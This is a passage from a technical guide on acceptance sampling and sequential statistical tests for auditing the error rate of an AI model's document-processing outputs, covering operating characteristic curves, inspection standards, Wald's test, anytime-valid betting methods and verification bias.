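Setting the acceptable error rate at whatever the company would like to see can cause many batches to be rejected. If the model normally gets 0.5% of invoices wrong, for example, a plan designed around 0.2% will reject about half of all batches. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, recommend first analysing past inspection results to learn the usual error rate and how much it varies. They add that when the usual rate is uncertain, it is better to guess too high, because that wastes less inspection than guessing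 too low.

### Two operating characteristic curves

An operating characteristic curve gives a plan's chance of accepting a batch at each true error rate. Here are points on the curves for the zero-error plan and the plan that allows four errors:

| True error rate | Wrong invoices per 100,000 | Accepted by (299, 0) | Accepted by (913, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 74.1% | 99.8% |
| 0.2% | 200 | 55.0% | 96.2% |
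| 0.3% | 300 | 40.7% | 85.7% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 22.3% | 52.0% |
| 0.7% | 700 | 12.2% | 23.5% |
| 1.0% | 1,000 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1.5% | 1,500 | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Both plans give the same protection at a 1% error rate. The larger plan's 614 extra checks reduce needless rejections, from 45% of batches under the zero-error plan to about 4% when the error rate is an acceptable 0.2%. Even at 0.1%, the zero-error plan rejects a quarter of batches.

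Neither risk applies to error rates between 0.2% and 1%, which Klie and colleagues call the indifference zone. At 0.5%, the larger plan is about as likely to accept a batch as to reject it. If the company would be unhappy to release 500 wrong invoices, it has set its unacceptable rate too high.

A consumer's risk of 5% means that a bad batch has a 5% chance of being accepted. Reading it as the share of accepted batches that are bad is a mistake, and Klie and colleagues make a similar one at one point. That share also depends on how often bad batches arrive. If one month in ten has an error rate of 1% and the others 0.2%, about 0.6% of the accepted months will be bad. If every month is at 1%, every accepted month will be bad, though the company will accept only one in twenty.

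### Why "check 10%" gives uneven protection

Like the zero-error rule, the binomial formula ignores batch size, so NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* assumes a batch so large that removing the sample hardly changes what remains.

Many companies nevertheless check a fixed share of each batch. Suppose an inspector checks 10% of a batch and accepts it only if the sample contains no errors. The last column shows a fixed sample of 299 outputs for comparison.

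| Batch size | 10% sample | Accepts a batch with 0.2% errors | Accepts a batch with 1% errors | Fixed sample of 299 accepts a batch with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 90% | 59% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 81% | 35% | 2.8% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 35% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | almost never | almost never | 4.9% |

The 10% rule accepts most of the bad batches when batches are smallest. When they are largest, it requires 10,000 checks per batch and rejects practically every batch, good or bad. The fixed sample's protection against a bad batch is roughly constant for batches of 1,000 invoices or more, and slightly higher for smaller ones.

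When the sample is a large part of the batch, the company needs the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for drawing without replacement. If a batch of N outputs contains D errors, then:

P(X = k) = C(D, k) × C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n)

Klie and colleagues use the common rule that the binomial is good enough if the sample is less than a tenth of the batch. For a batch of 1,000 invoices, the binomial calculation gives a sample size of 913, while the exact one gives only 506, with two errors allowed. For a batch of 100,000, where 913 is less than 1%, the two calculations almost agree.

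*Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) raises another problem with small batches. ISO's plans for isolated batches limit the risk for the whole batch, including the sample, and not for the uninspected part. Suppose a batch of 1,000 invoices has ten errors and the sample of 506 catches two. The company corrects those two and accepts the batch, but the 494 unchecked invoices contain eight errors, a rate of 1.6%. In a batch of 100,000 this effect is negligible.

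Dividing a month's work into smaller batches increases the total number of checks, because each batch needs its own sample. Separate batches for digital files and handwritten scans each need about 913 checks, or 1,826 in total, and the company can make only 1,000. It could double both rates for each batch, to 0.4% and 2%, which reduces each sample to 456. Or it could use most of its checks on the scans and accept a weaker guarantee for the digital files.

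### Taking a second sample

A very good or very bad batch usually shows itself early. Double sampling makes use of this by starting with a smaller sample and drawing another only if the result is unclear. One double plan that meets both of the company's risks works as follows:

1. Check 470 invoices. Accept the batch if there are no errors and reject it if there are five or more.
2. If there are one to four errors, check another 470. Accept the batch if the two samples together contain at most four.

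The plan accepts 95.9% of batches when the error rate is 0.2% and 4.7% when it is 1%. At 0.2%, the company needs the second sample about 61% of the time, so it makes 755 checks on average instead of 913. At 0.5%, where the first sample is least likely to be enough for a decision, the average is about 850. The maximum is 940, so staff still have to be available for a full month's checking.

Dodge and Romig found that double sampling generally reduced inspection by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as 50%, in the part of their tables they considered most useful. They warned that interrupting work to go back for a second sample can cost more than the reduced inspection saves. That should matter less when a computer can retrieve any invoice, though reviewers booked for only one round would still have to be rebooked. They also noticed that people tend to like double plans because a borderline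 batch gets a second chance.

Klie and colleagues report that double sampling usually needed at least as many checks as single sampling, unless the inspector stopped the second sample early. The sample sizes they list for the version without early stopping are whole numbers, which suggests that their simulation counted both samples every time. If so, the result does not contradict the older finding.

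### Checking the batches that fail

A plan needs a rule for what happens after a rejection. In Dodge and Romig's scheme, called rectifying inspection, inspectors check every item in a rejected batch and correct each error they find. They also correct the errors found in the samples of accepted batches. The error rate after all this, averaged over many batches, is the average outgoing quality (AOQ). For a batch of N outputs:

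AOQ = p × P(accept) × (N − n) / N

The formula assumes that inspectors never miss an error, so that a rejected batch ends up with none. The company's plan gives these results for batches of 100,000:

| Error rate before inspection | Batches accepted | Average error rate afterwards | Average checks per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.10% | 1,200 |
| 0.2% | 96.2% | 0.19% | 4,700 |
| 0.4% | 69.7% | 0.28% | 31,000 |
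| 0.7% | 23.5% | 0.16% | 77,000 |
| 1.0% | 5.0% | 0.05% | 95,000 |

As the model's error rate increases, the average outgoing error rate rises at first, then falls because inspectors end up checking nearly everything. Its highest value, here about 0.28%, is the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL). The long-run average after inspection cannot exceed this limit, however bad the incoming invoices are, but a single accepted batch can be much worse.

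Dodge and Romig offered two sets of tables. One limits the consumer's risk for each batch, which suits batches that stay together, such as a set of records delivered to one client. The other limits the long-run average share of defective items left after inspection, which suits items that go into a common store. Supplier payments are closer to the second case if the company cares about its total losses over the year.

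Rectifying inspection also changes which plan requires the fewest checks. Dodge and Romig give the example of a batch of 1,000 items with an unacceptable error rate of 3%, a consumer's risk of 10% and a usual error rate of 0.45%. A sample of 75 with no errors allowed rejects 28.7% of batches with the usual error rate, and the full checks that follow raise the average to 340 items per batch. A sample of 170 with two errors allowed averages only 205, the lowest total of any plan they compare. The difference is far greater for the invoice company. At an error rate of 0.2%, the zero-error plan averages about 45,000 checks a month, against 4,700 for the plan that allows four errors.

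The company has neither number. At 1,000 checks a month, it would need more than eight years to check one rejected batch, so it has to decide beforehand what else to do when a batch is rejected. It might hold the payments, find out what went wrong, run the invoices through a corrected or different model, and then draw a new sample. The AOQ formula would no longer apply, because the second model also makes mistakes.

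The company shouldn't draw another sample from the same unchanged batch. If it uses the zero-error plan and allows itself three attempts, a batch with 1% errors has a 14% chance of passing instead of 5%. Under the 1963 military standard, the Department of Defense allowed a supplier to resubmit a rejected batch only after re-examining or retesting every unit and removing or correcting the defects.

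In Dodge and Romig's experience, the cost of full inspection pushed manufacturers to find the cause of the defects, and the long-run outgoing defect rate was rarely more than half the AOQL. The same pressure can apply to a team that maintains an AI model, provided that the team bears the cost of rejected batches.

### From Bell's tables to the current standards

Dodge and Romig, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, date the idea of consumer's risk to 1924 and the AOQL to 1927. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) explains how to protect the buyer at the lowest inspection cost. The 1941 paper published tables that a factory could use without doing the mathematics. Mary Torrey and Ruth Bender did the long computations for the tables.

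According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, the 1950 military standard MIL-STD-105A combined army and navy tables from the Second World War with research at Columbia University. A working group from the United States, Britain and Canada prepared the 1963 version, 105D. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) names Dodge as a leading contributor to 105D. The American National Standards Institute adopted 105D in 1971 as Z1.4, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it with minor changes in 1974 as ISO 2859.

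The last military version, 105E, appeared in 1989, and the Department of Defense cancelled it in 1995. ASTM, a standards organisation that republished the plans for civilian use, describes the aim of the preferred replacement, MIL-STD-1916, as moving from detecting defects by inspection to preventing them. The replacement's plans accept a batch only when the sample has no defects, so, like the zero-error plan, they tend to reject good batches.

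The civilian successors are still in use. ISO lists the third edition of ISO 2859-1 as published in January 2026. It adds a procedure for skipping inspection of some batches from a proven supplier, and it replaces the printed operating characteristic curves with instructions for calculating them. The active U.S. standard is ANSI/ASQ Z1.4-2003, reaffirmed in 2018. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, reports plans to revise the U.S. standard to match ISO's changes.

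### What an acceptance quality limit promises

These standards list plans by acceptance quality limit (AQL), which older versions call the acceptable quality level. The AQL is the highest average error rate that the buyer considers satisfactory over a continuing series of batches. A plan will accept most batches if the average error rate is at or below the AQL, so it mainly protects the producer.

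A plan with an AQL of 0.25% can accept batches with error rates well above 0.25%. For a batch of 100,000 at this AQL, the military tables prescribe a sample of 500 at the ordinary level of inspection and allow three errors. That plan accepts 96% of batches with an error rate of 0.25% and 26% of batches with a rate of 1%. The company's own plan, designed for both risks, accepts only 5% of the batches with a 1% rate.

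The Department of Defense said that the AQL alone does not describe the buyer's protection for individual batches, and referred users to the operating characteristic curve. Much of the standards' protection comes from rules that tighten inspection after repeated rejections, and those rules require a series of batches. For an isolated batch, the Department of Defense advised choosing a plan by its consumer's risk at a stated limiting error rate. A company processing a one-off archive of old invoices should do the same, or design its own (n, c).

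The standards prescribe larger samples for larger batches, 80 for a batch of 1,000 and 500 for a batch of 100,000. Unlike under the 10% rule, the share inspected falls as the batch grows, here from 8% to 0.5%. The larger sample makes the decision more reliable, which matters more for a large batch because a wrong decision has greater consequences.

If a vendor offers a document-processing contract "at AQL 1%", the buyer should ask for the sample size, the number of errors allowed, and the chance of accepting a batch whose error rate the buyer would find unacceptable. Under the standard, an AQL gives a supplier no right to knowingly deliver defective units, so the vendor still has to correct any invoice it knows to be wrong.

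### Acceptance sampling on labelled data

Klie and colleagues studied acceptance sampling for data annotation, the labelling of examples for training and testing AI models. Checking these labels resembles checking AI outputs, because an expert inspects some of them and marks each one right or wrong. They found that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate.

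The study compared two quality standards. The strict one had an acceptable rate of 1%, an unacceptable rate of 3%, a producer's risk of 1% and a consumer's risk of 10%. The relaxed one had rates of 2% and 5% and risks of 5% and 20%. The alternative was a confidence interval around the estimated error rate, with a margin of one percentage point under the strict standard and two under the relaxed one. Calculating the sample size for an interval requires guessing the error rate beforehand, so the study used both the acceptable and the unacceptable rate.

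The main comparison was a calculation for a batch of 1,000. The study then simulated 1,000 inspections on each of two public datasets whose errors earlier researchers had already found. CoNLL 2003, a set of news sentences with names marked, had errors in 217 of 3,380 sentences, or 6.4%. IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, had 499 errors in 24,799 items, or 2.0%. These were the average sample sizes:

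| Dataset and standard | Fixed plan | Interval, guessing the acceptable rate | Interval, guessing the unacceptable rate | Sequential plan with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL, strict | 585 | 803 | 1,389 | 92 |
| CoNLL, relaxed | 278 | 288 | 443 | 98 |
| IMDB, strict | 682 | 992 | 1,993 | 462 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 305 | 260 | 501 | 155 |

The large savings come from the sequential plan, in which the inspector decides after every item whether to stop. Compared with the smaller of the two intervals, a fixed plan needed 27% and 31% fewer checks on the two datasets under the strict standard. Under the relaxed standard, it needed 3% fewer on one dataset and 17% more on the other. These percentages depend on the chosen margins, since a wider interval needs a smaller sample. Under the relaxed standard, a company that wants to estimate its error rate as well as decide about the batch needs few,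 if any, more checks than a fixed plan.

The table also shows that batch size has little effect on the number of checks needed. IMDB is more than seven times as large as CoNLL, but under the strict standard its fixed plan needs only 17% more checks.

The plans mostly made the expected decisions. They rejected almost every sample from CoNLL, whose error rate is above the unacceptable rate under both standards. They accepted most samples from IMDB under the relaxed standard, but their decisions were mixed under the strict one, where IMDB's error rate falls between the acceptable and unacceptable rates. Klie and colleagues counted each CoNLL sentence as one unit to limit the effect of clustered errors. They note that nobody had yet tried the methods in a live annotation project.

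### Deming's objection

In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), W. Edwards Deming argued that acceptance sampling is usually a mistake, relying on a theorem that Alexander Mood published in 1943. If a process is stable, so that every output has the same chance of being an error, independently of the others, then the number of errors in a random sample is unrelated to the number in the rest of the batch. The sample can help to estimate the process's error rate, but it provides no more information about the rest of its batch than about any other batch from that process.

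Suppose the model gets 0.2% of invoices wrong every month. Under the zero-error plan, the company rejects 45% of its batches, but the unchecked invoices have an average error rate of 0.2% in both rejected and accepted batches. The rejections therefore don't help the company choose which months to recheck. The plan that allows four errors leads to fewer needless rejections, but the batches rejected under it are no worse than the others either.

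For a stable process, Deming proposed checking everything or nothing, depending on cost. If k1 is the cost of checking one item and k2 is the cost of letting an error through, then:

check every item if p > k1 / k2, and none if p < k1 / k2

If a check costs $5 and a wrong invoice costs $200 to correct, checking saves money when the error rate is above 2.5%. With an error rate of 10% on handwritten scans and 0.5% on digital files, the company should check all the scans and none of the digital files. It still needs a random sample to estimate those two rates, but it doesn't need to accept or reject each month's batch.

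But an AI model's error rate often varies from batch to batch. It can depend on the document type, the supplier's layout, the scan quality and the model version. Suppose half of all batches have an error rate of 0.2% and the other half 1%, and the company doesn't know which are which. The plan with 913 checks then separates them well. The batches it accepts have an average error rate of 0.24%, and those it rejects have 0.97%. The sample gives information about the unchecked invoices in this case because a batch with many errors in its sample probably has a high error rate throughout.

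This reply works only if the error rate varies between batches. If every month contains the same mix of digital files and scans, the monthly error rate is stable even though the two types differ greatly, and Deming's objection applies in full. The company would have to batch the two types separately. ISO similarly tells manufacturers to apply the standard separately to each producer or production process, and one model reading two very different kinds of document is arguably two processes.

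Deming's objection still partly holds after the types are separated. If scans always have a 10% error rate and digital files always have 0.5%, each type is a stable process, and his cost rule is the better guide for both. Acceptance sampling is most useful when a batch can go bad without warning, for example after a model update, a scanner fault or a change in a large supplier's layout.

To check how much its error rate changes, the company can follow Dodge and Romig's suggestion and test whether the results of at least 25 recent batches vary more than chance allows. With 913 checks per batch and a steady error rate of 0.2%, it should find about two errors per batch on average, and five or more in roughly one batch in 25. If several batches have eight or ten errors, the rate is changing and accepting or rejecting each batch makes sense. Collecting 25 monthly batches would take two years,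 but the company can make much the same comparison sooner between suppliers or document types. If the counts vary no more than chance predicts, the company would do better to pool its samples into one estimate and spend the remaining checks where errors are most likely.

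## When to stop inspecting: sequential tests

Under the fixed plan, the inspector checks 913 invoices before deciding anything, and the double plan allows stopping early at only one point. Letting the inspector stop after any invoice can save around half the checks, but the inspector then needs a stopping rule designed for this, not an ordinary confidence bound.

### Why repeated looks break the guarantee

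Suppose an inspector recalculates the ordinary 95% upper bound after every invoice and releases the batch as soon as the bound falls to 1%. With no errors, that happens at the 299th check. With one error it happens at the 473rd, and so on. If the batch's true error rate is 1%, the chance of a wrong release grows with each opportunity:

| Invoices checked | Errors allowed at that point | Chance that the inspector has released the batch by then |
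|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |
| 913 | 4 | 11.8% |

An inspector who had picked any one of these sample sizes in advance would have made the mistake about 5% of the time. An inspector who keeps checking makes it more often, because different samples look misleadingly good at different points and each check is another chance to be misled. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an ordinary test is certain to reach the wrong conclusion eventually if the inspector checks continuously and the data never run out.

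Spencer and Kevan de Lopez (2017), in *Item-by-item sampling for promotional purposes*, addressed the same problem for database records. Their method lets a company state that there is a 95% probability that fewer than 5% of its records are wrong. For a database of 300 records, the checker can stop after 50 records with no errors, 77 with one or 101 with two. They calculated that with a maximum of 103 checks, the chance of making this statement when it is false stays below 10%. They considered this risk acceptable for advertising and suggested fewer stopping points where it isn't. The 95% figure also assumes that every possible number of errors, from none to 300, was equally likely before checking began, which few companies would believe of their own database.

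### Wald's test, step by step

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, accounts for the inspector checking the results repeatedly. After each output, the inspector calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the error rate is 1%, divided by their probability if it is 0.2%. These are the two error rates that the company chose for its fixed plan. A high ratio is evidence that the batch is bad.

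It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios. Let p0 be the acceptable rate, p1 the unacceptable rate, α the producer's risk and β the consumer's risk. The test then works as follows:

1. Start the log ratio at zero.
2. After an error, add ln(p1 / p0). After a correct output, add ln((1 − p1) / (1 − p0)), which is negative.
3. Reject the batch if the log ratio reaches ln((1 − β) / α), and accept it if the log ratio falls to ln(β / (1 − α)). Otherwise check another output.

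For the invoice company, each error adds ln 5, or 1.609, and each correct invoice subtracts 0.00805, so one error offsets about 200 correct invoices. With both risks at 5%, the boundaries are ±ln 19, or ±2.944. If the company finds no errors, it accepts after 366 invoices (2.944 / 0.00805 = 365.8, rounded up).

The inspector doesn't have to calculate logarithms during the audit. *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) gives the boundaries as counts, and for the invoices they come to:

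| Errors found | Accept when the number of checks reaches | Reject if all these errors came within the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 366 | – |
| 1 | 567 | – |
| 2 | 768 | 36 |
| 3 | 969 | 237 |
| 4 | 1,170 | 438 |
| 5 | 1,371 | 639 |

### How many checks it takes

Wald also approximated the average number of checks as the average log ratio at the end of the test divided by the average change per output. If the true rate is 0.2%, the average change is 0.002 × 1.609 − 0.998 × 0.00805 = −0.00481. The test ends at the lower boundary 95% of the time and at the upper one 5% of the time, so the average log ratio at the end is −2.65 and the average number of checks is about 550. If the true rate is 1%, the average change is +0.00813 and the same calculation gives 326 checks.

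Both figures are too low. As *Wald-Kernel* (2015) explains, the approximation assumes that a single output moves the log ratio by very little compared with the distance to the boundaries. Here one error covers more than half of that distance, so the log ratio usually jumps well past the upper boundary. Working through the binomial probabilities stage by stage gives an average of about 570 checks at 0.2% and 400 at 1%:

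| True error rate | Batches accepted | Average number of checks | Still undecided after 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 450 | 1% |
| 0.2% | 97.1% | 570 | 7% |
| 0.3% | 89% | 700 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 54% | 800 | 25% |
| 0.7% | 22% | 640 | 18% |
| 1.0% | 5.1% | 400 | 6% |
| 2.0% | 0.1% | 150 | 0% |

The test needs the most checks on average when the error rate is about 0.5%, because errors then raise the log ratio about as fast as correct invoices lower it. Even then, the average is below the fixed plan's 913 checks.

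The producer's risk comes out at 2.9%, lower than the company asked for, and the consumer's risk at 5.1%, slightly higher. *Exact boundaries in sequential testing for phase-type distributions* (2013) describes Wald's boundary formulas as simple bounds that most people use as approximations. If the boundaries give exactly the stated risks, no other test with those risks needs fewer checks on average at either of the two rates.

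The company saves 37% of the fixed plan's checks when the true rate is 0.2%, and 57% when it is 1%. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the saving for an idealised model in which evidence accumulates smoothly. With both risks at 5%, the average saving was 51%, and with any other pair of equal risks it was between 36% and 75%. These savings apply only when the true rate is one of the two being tested. Under the same model, a sequential test would need about 25% more observations than a fixed one if the company cut both risks to 0.1% and the true rate lay midway between the two tested rates.

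### Limits and practical problems

Wald's test has no maximum sample size, but the invoice company can make only 1,000 checks a month. If the company rejected every batch still undecided after 1,000 checks, the producer's risk would rise from 2.9% to 10%. It could instead accept an undecided batch if the 1,000 checked invoices contain four errors or fewer. The two risks would then be about 5.3% and 5.7%, which most companies could tolerate.

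ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017) includes such a cap and accounts for it when calculating the risks. It puts the maximum saving on very good batches at 85%, against 37% for double sampling. According to the standard, however, inspectors misunderstand sequential rules more easily, nobody can schedule the work exactly, and the method is worthwhile only when checking an item is expensive compared with the overheads of inspection. The company has to choose the type of plan before inspection starts, because switching partway through in response to the results can drastically change the risks.

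A company that can't decide after every item can use multiple sampling, which extends double sampling to more than two samples. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a plan that takes up to six samples of 46 items each and has nearly the same operating characteristic curve as a single sample of 134.

The order of checking matters more in a sequential test than in a fixed plan. If the inspector works through one supplier at a time and stops at the 366th invoice, the result may describe only the first few suppliers. The company can avoid this by drawing 1,000 invoices at random and having the inspector check them in random order.

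The sequential plans also assume that errors occur independently. The British Standards Institution's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* advises marking the whole item as good or bad if one fault in it may share a cause with others. Otherwise, a single invoice with three wrong fields could be enough to reject the batch if it is inspected early.

### Testing by betting

Wald's test requires the inspector to choose two error rates and a stopping rule in advance. An anytime-valid test keeps its guarantee however often the inspector checks the results and whatever the reason for stopping, even an unplanned reason such as the end of the workday. These tests are easiest to understand as a series of bets.

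The inspector starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the batch's error rate is 1% or more. The odds must be fair if the rate is exactly 1%. One such bet multiplies wealth by 0.998 / 0.99, or 1.008, if the next invoice is correct, and by 0.002 / 0.01, or 0.2, if it is wrong. At an error rate of 1%, the average multiplier is:

0.99 × (0.998 / 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1

At higher rates, the average is below 1. So if the batch is bad, the inspector cannot expect to make money, and a large wealth is evidence that the batch is good. The inspector rejects the claim that the batch is bad, and releases it, when wealth reaches 1 / d, where d is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. With d = 5%, the target is 20.

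The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. If wealth starts at 1, never goes below zero and does not grow on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1 / d is at most d. For example, suppose the inspector stops when wealth reaches 20 (d = 0.05). Average wealth is still at most 1, so the chance of reaching 20 can't be above 5%, because those cases alone would bring the average above 20 × 0.05 = 1.

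Statisticians call this kind of wealth process an e-process, meaning that if the claim being tested is true, the expected wealth is at most 1 no matter when the inspector chooses to stop.

This bet uses the inverse of Wald's likelihood ratio. Wealth reaches 20 after 373 correct invoices in a row, against 366 in Wald's test, because the boundary is now ln 20 instead of ln 19. The higher boundary requires seven more checks but guarantees that the consumer's risk is at most 5%. To stop bad batches too, the inspector can use a second account to bet against an error rate of 0.2% or less. An error multiplies that account by 5 and a correct invoice multiplies it by 0.992. The company holds the batch if the account reaches 20.

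### What the guarantee costs

The number of extra checks depends on how the inspector bets. These are the checks needed to conclude that the error rate is below 1%:

| Method | No errors | One error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bound, with one look planned in advance | 299 | 473 |
| Bet everything on there being no errors | 299 | never |
| Bet as if the true rate were 0.2% | 373 | 574 |
| Spread the bets evenly over all possible rates | 984 | 1,262 |

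The second row is the zero-error rule in another form. Each correct invoice multiplies wealth by 1 / 0.99, and a single error reduces it to zero and ends the test. If the batch is perfect, this requires no extra inspections. The third row is a reasonable compromise for a company that has some idea of its usual error rate. The last row is for a company that has no idea, and it requires more inspections because most of the starting wealth is bet on rates such as 30% or 80%.

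The same approach can produce an interval for the error rate. For each candidate rate v, the inspector runs a separate betting test of the claim that the true rate is v, and keeps the candidates whose tests have not reached a wealth of 1 / d. The intervals after each check form a confidence sequence. With probability at least 1 − d, every interval in the sequence contains the true rate, so the inspector can stop when the interval is narrow enough.

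With bets spread evenly over all rates, the rule has a simple formula. After n checks and k errors, keep v if:

C(n, k) × v^k × (1 − v)^(n − k) > d / (n + 1)

For 10 errors in 1,000 invoices, this gives an interval from 0.21% to 2.79%. The ordinary two-sided 95% interval is 0.48% to 1.83%, about half as wide. Better-chosen bets would make the first interval narrower, but it would still be wider than the ordinary one.

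### Choosing the next output from earlier results

Each bet only has to be fair given what the inspector already knows. The inspector can therefore use earlier findings to decide which kind of output to check next, as long as they make that choice and set the stake before seeing the result.

Suppose the company wants to test the claim that no group making up at least 5% of its invoices has an error rate above 2%. After finding a few errors on handwritten scans, the auditor starts sampling only those scans at random. If the auditor bets as if 10% of the scans were wrong, an error multiplies wealth by 0.10 / 0.02 = 5 and a correct scan multiplies it by 0.90 / 0.98 = 0.918. If 10% really are wrong, the auditor needs to check a little over 40 scans on average to reject the claim. Scans are a tenth of the month's invoices, so a random sample of the whole month would need more than 400 invoices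 to include that many scans.

The result shows that the company has a bad group, but like any targeted search it does not estimate the month's error rate.

Zhou and colleagues developed this kind of audit for AI systems, using two betting accounts. The first holds bets against the claim that the system has no failing group of a given minimum size. The second tests the auditor's claim that they can find such a group, and the system passes if this account reaches the target. Zhou and colleagues start the second account only after a set number of checks. They prove that before then, no anytime-valid test could be more likely to pass a good system than a bad one.

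They compared four ways of betting. The basic one assumes a fixed failure rate, and another estimates the rate from earlier results. The other two divide the starting wealth among bets that begin at different times, because an auditor usually needs a while to find the weak group and would lose wealth in the meantime.

The first experiment simulated a model's right and wrong answers to GPQA, a public set of 448 hard science questions. The required accuracy was 85%. In some versions, accuracy was low in chemistry, from 25–40% in the worst case to 60–77% in the mildest. An automatic auditor predicted where the model would fail and retrained itself after every answer it checked, up to a limit of 250. Each experiment was repeated 100 times.

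The adaptive auditor found the failing group much more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans. The best bets combined an estimated failure rate with different starting times. An auditor who already knew which group was failing could finish in 15 to 25 checks. When the simulated model had no failing group, all the methods passed it at high rates.

The auditors with fixed plans often passed models that had a failing group. Those passes were formally correct, since they meant only that the auditors could not find the failure. But a manager who reads "the system passed the audit" will probably take it to mean that the system works. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass supports that conclusion only if the auditor would eventually find a failing group whenever one exists, and they warn against broad claims based on a weak auditor.

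The second experiment is closer to document processing. A language model had extracted 28 kinds of information, such as housing problems and patients' contacts, from 81 clinical notes, and human annotators had labelled all 2,268 results. Overall agreement was 88%, but it ranged from 58% to 100% between categories, and 11 of the 28 were below the required 83%. Over 40 repeated audits, the adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. The betting method that did best in the first experiment also did best here, except for an auditor given the weak categories in advance.

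The study used real notes, but the labels already existed, so it was a replay rather than a live audit. The auditor was a program, and human auditors may choose what to check better or worse. The figure of as few as 20 checks depends on large failures, with groups that are wrong at least a quarter of the time. Detecting that a group of invoices with 3% errors exceeds a 2% limit would take hundreds of checks or more, however well the auditor chose.

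### Estimating an average with fewer labels

An auditor who wants the average error rate can also choose outputs adaptively, but has to correct for the choice. *CELEUS* (2026) does this for a fixed set of outputs. It first uses a smaller model to help predict how likely each output is to be wrong. At each step, it draws one output at random, with a higher chance for those whose predictions are less certain, and has it checked. It then adds the known results to the predictions for all other outputs, and corrects the total by the error in the prediction for the output just checked, divided by that output's selection probability. The corrected total is right on average given everything seen so far, so it can be used to build a confidence sequence by betting.

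The main tests used three public datasets: SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and AG News (the topics of news stories). The method stopped when its 95% interval for the error rate was five percentage points wide. The table gives the median number of labels over 50 runs with six pairs of models:

| Dataset | Outputs | Standard betting interval, uniform sampling | CELEUS interval, uniform sampling, no predictions | Full method |
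|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than the standard interval. Between 62% and 82% of that saving comes from how it builds its interval, since the version with uniform sampling and no predictions also achieves it. Choosing which outputs to label and predicting their errors reduced the number of labels by a further 18% to 37%. On a separate test with free-form text and a toxicity score, the full method needed 29% fewer labels than the standard interval. That result may overstate the saving, because the researchers chose one setting after trying five values on the same data.

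*CELEUS* also tested whether the intervals contain the true value as often as they should. In a simulation designed to expose failures, the interval from Cer-Eval, an earlier method that regroups the outputs as results come in, missed the true value 16.1% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The betting methods missed it 2% to 3% of the time, so their intervals are somewhat wider than necessary.

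The guarantee holds only if the method makes its predictions before checking starts and leaves them unchanged, gives every remaining output a minimum chance of selection, and uses the actual selection probabilities in its corrections. Poor predictions do not invalidate the interval, but they can make it shrink very slowly. In tests on SST-2 that varied the quality of both the predictions and the choice of outputs to check, the number of labels ranged from 1,830 to 16,854. The highest figure is more than four times what uniform sampling without predictions needed in the main test. A company whose confidence scores are unreliable should therefore test them on a labelled sample before using them for the predictions.

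The comparison also leaves out the alternative that needs the fewest labels. A company that knows beforehand that it wants an interval five percentage points wide can draw one random sample of about 1,540 outputs, which is enough whatever the error rate, and calculate an ordinary 95% interval once. That is about half the lowest figure for the full method in the table. The full method's extra labels let the company look at the results at any time and stop for any reason. The invoice company has little use for that flexibility in a routine monthly estimate with a fixed budget of 1,000 checks. It would matter more in an investigation after a model update, when nobody knows in advance how many checks will be enough.

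## Which outputs to inspect: random, stratified and weighted samples

Many companies have people review only the outputs with low confidence scores and release the rest unchecked. Suppose that 90,000 of the month's 100,000 invoices have high scores and 1% of them are wrong, while the other 10,000 have low scores and 20% of them are wrong. If the company hired enough staff to check all 10,000 low-score invoices, they would correct 2,000 errors and leave 900. Their results would contain no information about those 900 errors, so if a supplier changed its layout and the error rate among high-score invoices doubled, the reviewers would not detect the increase.

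### Verification bias

The company can tell from the reviewed invoices only that the month contains between 2,000 and 92,000 errors, an error rate of 2% to 92%. It has already checked every low-score invoice, so it can narrow that range only by checking high-score ones.

The term verification bias comes from medicine, where patients with a normal test result rarely have the expensive follow-up that would show whether the test was right. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100 patients, and biopsies of 75 of them find cancer in 50. The scan is normal in the other 400, and biopsies of 40 of them find cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan seems to detect 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling each group's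 biopsy results up to the whole group gives about 67 cancers among the patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones, so the scan actually detects about 57%.

Reviewing only low-score invoices is the extreme version of this mistake. Every error the company finds is on a low-score invoice, so low scores appear to flag 100% of errors, when the true share is 2,000 out of 2,900, or 69%.

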